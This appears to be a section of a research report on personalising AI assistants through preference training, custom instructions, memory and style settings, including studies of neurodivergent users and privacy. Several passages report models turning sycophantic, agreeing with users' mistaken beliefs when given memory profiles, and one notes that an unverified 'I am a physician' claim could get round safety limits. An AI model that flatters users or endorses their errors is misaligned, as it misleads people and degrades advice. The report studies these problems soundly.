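Preference training on PRISM also changed the models' behaviour in ways that may not serve users well. On 10-point scales scored by a language model, the two trained models, pooled and personalised, were 0.50 points more sycophantic than the other two and 0.63 points more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rated conversations with these traits more highly, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Since the comparison groups the two trained models together, it doesn't show that personal vectors made the models more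 sycophantic.

Preference data doesn't always reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in English examples from Community Alignment, the chosen answer was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%. Developers may therefore be able to limit flattery through the data they collect. However, a reward personalised to one user could still learn a taste for flattery that pooled data would average out.

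### The people missing from these tests

None of these tests recruited people for their subject knowledge, or because they were autistic or spoke a dialect. P-SOUPS comes closest, with simulated users who want expert-level answers. PRISM's survey included questions about education and English proficiency, so researchers could check whether personalised models help people with limited English, at least among those who could take part in English. Its demographic questions did not cover autism, dialect or professional field.

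The average gain in PRISM-X, about 1.5 points, is compatible with very different outcomes for people with rare preferences. The average would be about the same if personal vectors improved ratings by 29 points for 5% of participants and did nothing for the rest, if everyone gained a little, or if most people gained slightly more and a few were worse off.

A sample of 530 is too small to tell these possibilities apart for a rare group. A need shared by 2% of participants would apply to about 11 people. Each made four first choices, so researchers would have 44 choices and a margin of error of about 14 points. That is several times the 3-point difference between the pooled and personalised models. A study that recruited a few hundred nephrologists or screen-reader users, and let them compare the two kinds of model on their own questions, could detect a benefit that a general sample would miss.

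## Adapting through instructions, memory and style settings

A kidney specialist who wants short, technical answers can ask for them. ChatGPT and Claude both have settings where users describe themselves or the answers they want, and the product adds that text to the model's prompt. The model's parameters stay the same, so nobody has to collect comparisons or retrain a reward model for that user.

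### What the settings put before the model

Custom instructions are text that the user writes once. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, they apply to every chat and can run to 1,500 characters on the cheapest plans and 5,000 on the others. Developers building products on OpenAI's models get a similar effect from a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes instructions for a whole account and separate instructions for a single project. Owners of business accounts can also add instructions that Claude follows for everyone in the organisation, according to Anthropic's *Set organization instructions*.

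With presets, users don't have to write anything. ChatGPT has a default personality and six others, including Efficient, which is concise and plain, and Professional, which uses the jargon of the user's field. OpenAI says a personality changes how ChatGPT communicates but not what it can do or which safety rules it follows. A saved memory that conflicts with the preset can override it. Claude has Formal, Concise and Explanatory presets and can also build a style from samples of a user's writing, according to Anthropic's *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style*.

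Memory requires the least effort from users. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. At first ChatGPT mostly saved facts when users asked it to. It now relies on a background process that summarises many conversations and updates the summary over time, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains. Claude also uses context from old chats in new ones, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites system prompts that users have extracted from such products. These prompts suggest that the assistant usually receives its memories as plain text at the start of each conversation.

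Instructions, memory and style settings can work because a model's output probabilities depend on everything in the prompt. An instruction can give the model information about the user that it would not otherwise have. It can also bring back behaviour that the model rarely shows by default, as when OLMo 2 wrote in African American English on request.

### What happens when the prompt describes a neurodivergent user

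Many neurodivergent people already write such prompts. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) describes research by Carik et al. on 61 Reddit communities, where users complained that default answers suited neurotypical readers. In response, some told the model their neurotype and the layout they wanted.

Gupta and Buryi tested what this achieves by putting 24 questions to a chat version of GPT-5 and to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The questions asked for help with planning, technical explanations, emotional support, or ways to act more "normal". Each model answered with no system prompt, with a profile of the user, and with the profile plus four instructions. The four invented profiles covered ADHD, autism, dyslexia, and autism combined with ADHD. The instructions were to use headings and lists, break tasks into small steps, acknowledge the user's experience before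 giving advice, and never advise "masking" (hiding one's neurodivergent traits). This produced 576 answers.

The study separates surface changes, such as those in tone, hedging and emoji, from structural changes in how an answer is organised. The table shows the average structural change compared with using no system prompt.

| Measure | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | +39 | +84 |
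| Headings per answer | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Words per numbered step | +6.0 | +12.6 |

The share of lines that were bullet points hardly changed. Hedging words such as "maybe" fell from about two per answer to fewer than one for every two answers, with or without the instructions. Emoji rose from almost none to about one per answer.

Gupta and Buryi conclude that the models changed the structure of their answers as well as the tone. But the instructions specified headings and small steps, so much of this result shows only that the models complied. Counting headings also can't show whether an explanation became easier to follow. Answers were 22% longer with the instructions, which a dyslexic reader might not welcome.

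Two AI judges scored how strongly each answer encouraged masking, from 0 to 4. Claude's average was 0.56 with no system prompt, 0.58 with the profile and 0.31 with the instructions added. GPT's averages were 0.78, 0.76 and 0.50. Another passage gives the averages with instructions as 0.29 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT, so the size of the drop is uncertain. One question came from a user whose boss kept telling them to "read the room". With no system prompt, both models coached the user in neurotypical meeting behaviour, but with the instructions they said there was no need to act normal and offered ways to work out what the boss meant.

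Describing the user therefore changed the layout and tone but barely changed how the answers dealt with masking until the prompt mentioned it. The profiles also listed preferences for format, detail and tone, so the study doesn't show what the word "autistic" would do by itself. No neurodivergent people rated the answers, and Gupta and Buryi make no claim about which version neurodivergent people would prefer.

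### Whether models keep to a preference

Models have often failed to follow preferences that users stated earlier in a conversation. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), models that received no reminder followed the user's preference less than 10% of the time after ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens.

Those models are now old, and performance has improved. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT applies what it remembers, for instance by suggesting meatless meals to a vegetarian. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's score for following preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% with the 2026 memory system, which still fails more than a quarter of the test cases.

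*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that even capable models got worse at following preferences as the context grew longer and as users expressed themselves less directly. In open-ended answers, the task closest to ordinary use, many models didn't apply preferences on their own. They also had trouble applying preferences to new kinds of situations.

High scores on dietary preferences would be little evidence that a model can follow a nephrologist's instruction to "assume I know the physiology." A vegetarian menu is easy to check, but the nephrologist's instruction affects every sentence of the answer, and it takes another specialist to judge whether the model succeeded.

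### Why an instruction may not be enough

To use instructions or style settings, users have to know what to ask for. Someone who finds answers tiring may not realise that the cause is the sympathetic opening or the number of headings. A model with memory could infer the preference from past complaints, but models follow implicit preferences least well.

Preference training also affects whether an instruction works. Suppose a user asks for the terse expert style, and the starting model would comply half the time. As in the earlier example, the reward model subtracts 1 point for the style, but it also adds something for following the instruction. If it adds 1.5 points, the expert style scores 0.5 higher than the alternative, and optimisation at λ = 0.1 raises its share to 99.3%. If it adds only 0.5 points, the style scores 0.5 lower and its share falls to 0.7%. The instruction therefore works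 only if the original raters valued following instructions more than they disliked the style.

These numbers are invented. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a simple request for brevity probably resembles the first case. A model may slip back into long, chatty answers because of its preference training or because it fails to recall a request made 50 messages earlier. The preference-following benchmarks don't distinguish between these causes.

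A model given a label such as "autistic" has to infer what the word implies. In earlier tests, GPT-4o-mini tended to portray an autistic character as struggling, and Claude 3 Opus gave condescending answers to users whose biographies mentioned little schooling. Gupta and Buryi also tried to measure stereotyping, but their two judges agreed no better than chance, so the scores can't show whether it occurred.

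Identifying oneself as a physician could cause a different problem, because a physician who asks about mortgages is a layperson. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 cases in which the user's stored memories included facts from areas of life irrelevant to the question. The median model let those facts distort its answers in 53% of cases. The researchers had searched for cases that cause models to fail, so everyday rates should be much lower. Users can reduce the risk by describing the answers they want instead of themselves, for example by asking for technical language in medicine and plain language elsewhere.

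### Memory and agreement

Personalised reward models lost accuracy on tests of safety and reasoning. Adding text to the prompt doesn't change the reward model, but it can make an assistant more sycophantic.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence closest to ordinary use. Thirty-eight students at American colleges sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries each over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table gives the sycophancy rate without context and the change, in percentage points, when the model also received a student's past chats or a memory profile distilled from them.

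| Model | No context | With past chats | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The profile was much shorter than the chats but had a larger effect in three of the models. It also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues think may matter more than the facts about the user. If so, developers could remove much of the harm by rewording that instruction.

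*From Preference Data to Personalization* tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each designed to get the assistant to agree with a particular invented user when it shouldn't. Adding that user's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding a different user's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone did not explain the increase. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, the profile's effect fell to 3.9 points. Distance may also weaken the effect of useful preferences.

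How a product extracts memories matters too. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals, then asked the model a question that it would get wrong if it relied on that belief. The model saw either the whole earlier conversation or only what one of three commercial memory products had stored from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without context.

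| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. Mem0 stored only 1.3 short memories per moral conversation on average. Across the models tested, Mem0's sycophancy rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake. Storing the assistant's side of the conversation, or a summary of the whole exchange, substantially reduced sycophancy without worsening factual recall.

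GPT-5.2 showed a large increase on moral questions, while GPT 5.1 showed no change in the student study. This may be because the students' profiles were general, whereas these memories contained a belief chosen to mislead the model on the specific question it was asked. The conversations were synthetic, and the three products are separate from the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude.

The same mechanism can help a user who is right. When the stored belief was correct, memory corrected 72% to 87% of the models' wrong answers on moral questions and 38% to 43% of those on science and medicine. A nephrologist's remembered views could improve answers about dialysis, but the same person's misconceptions about vaccines or tax could make answers on those subjects worse. The assistant would have to distinguish the subjects the person knows well from those they don't.

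### What users give up in privacy

To adapt through memory, an assistant has to keep information about the user, and removing that information can take several steps. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. OpenAI advises users to delete both, along with any file or other source that contains the information, and says it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The memory summary can leave things out, and the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that influenced it, so users can't fully check what information the model had. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user turns this off.

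In ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI's newer memory system is off by default, and the agreement that covers patient data under American law doesn't extend to it. Staff who turn it on should not enter patients' health information while using it. Clinicians can still use custom instructions to ask for technical answers.

Both companies let users opt out of memory for a single conversation. Anthropic says Claude's incognito mode neither uses nor adds to memory, and ChatGPT has temporary chats that users can set to ignore existing memories. An autistic user can also ask for literal, direct answers without mentioning autism. This discloses less, but perhaps more than it seems to. Gârbacea (2026) warns in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a system can infer health conditions and political views from apparently harmless preferences.

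### How much a user should be able to change

Gârbacea wants developers to stop training models for an average user and adapt them to individuals, using prompts for immediate needs and further training for lasting ones. The proposal would let users control what mainly affects themselves, but rules that protect other people would be universal. Users could freely choose tone, length, format and how much expertise an answer assumes. Value-laden topics and vulnerable users would need safeguards, such as letting people see and correct what the system has learned about them. Factual accuracy and safety-critical information would not vary with users' preferences.

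*Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), by Hannah Rose Kirk and co-authors, argues that society should set limits on how users personalise a model. In its framework, national and international rules set the outer limits, organisations can add their own restrictions, and users adapt the model within both. A user could choose tone and depth but could not switch off safety limits. The treatment of facts is less clear, because whether a user could get a slanted account would depend on whether a government or company had ruled it out.

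The two proposals are more similar than their titles suggest, since Gârbacea also calls for "bounded personalization", with open, contestable procedures for setting the bounds. Existing products already have some of these layers. ChatGPT's personalities leave its safety rules in place, and the owner of a business account can give Claude instructions that apply to every employee.

Gârbacea argues that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. The experiments on sycophancy count against this, because a memory profile can worsen the advice given to people with ordinary tastes. They also show that a change in tone can affect the substance of advice, so an assistant asked to be supportive may endorse a bad decision.

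Requests for more depth can similarly conflict with safety limits. A physician may need details about overdoses that an assistant would be more careful about giving a stranger, but anyone can type "I am a physician" into a settings box. If the assistant acts on that claim, anyone can use a style setting to bypass a safety rule, and if it ignores the claim, physicians get the same answer as laypeople.

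In their experiment, Gupta and Buryi instructed models never to give masking advice, which raises the question of who should decide for a vulnerable group. They cite psychological research linking masking to distress, and this is a reason for caution. But an autistic person preparing for a job interview might understand that risk and still want to know how to come across as neurotypical. Under Gârbacea's principle, the choice belongs to that person because it mainly affects them, but the same framework lists vulnerable people among the cases that need safeguards. A default that the user can knowingly override, rather than an absolute ban, would address both concerns.
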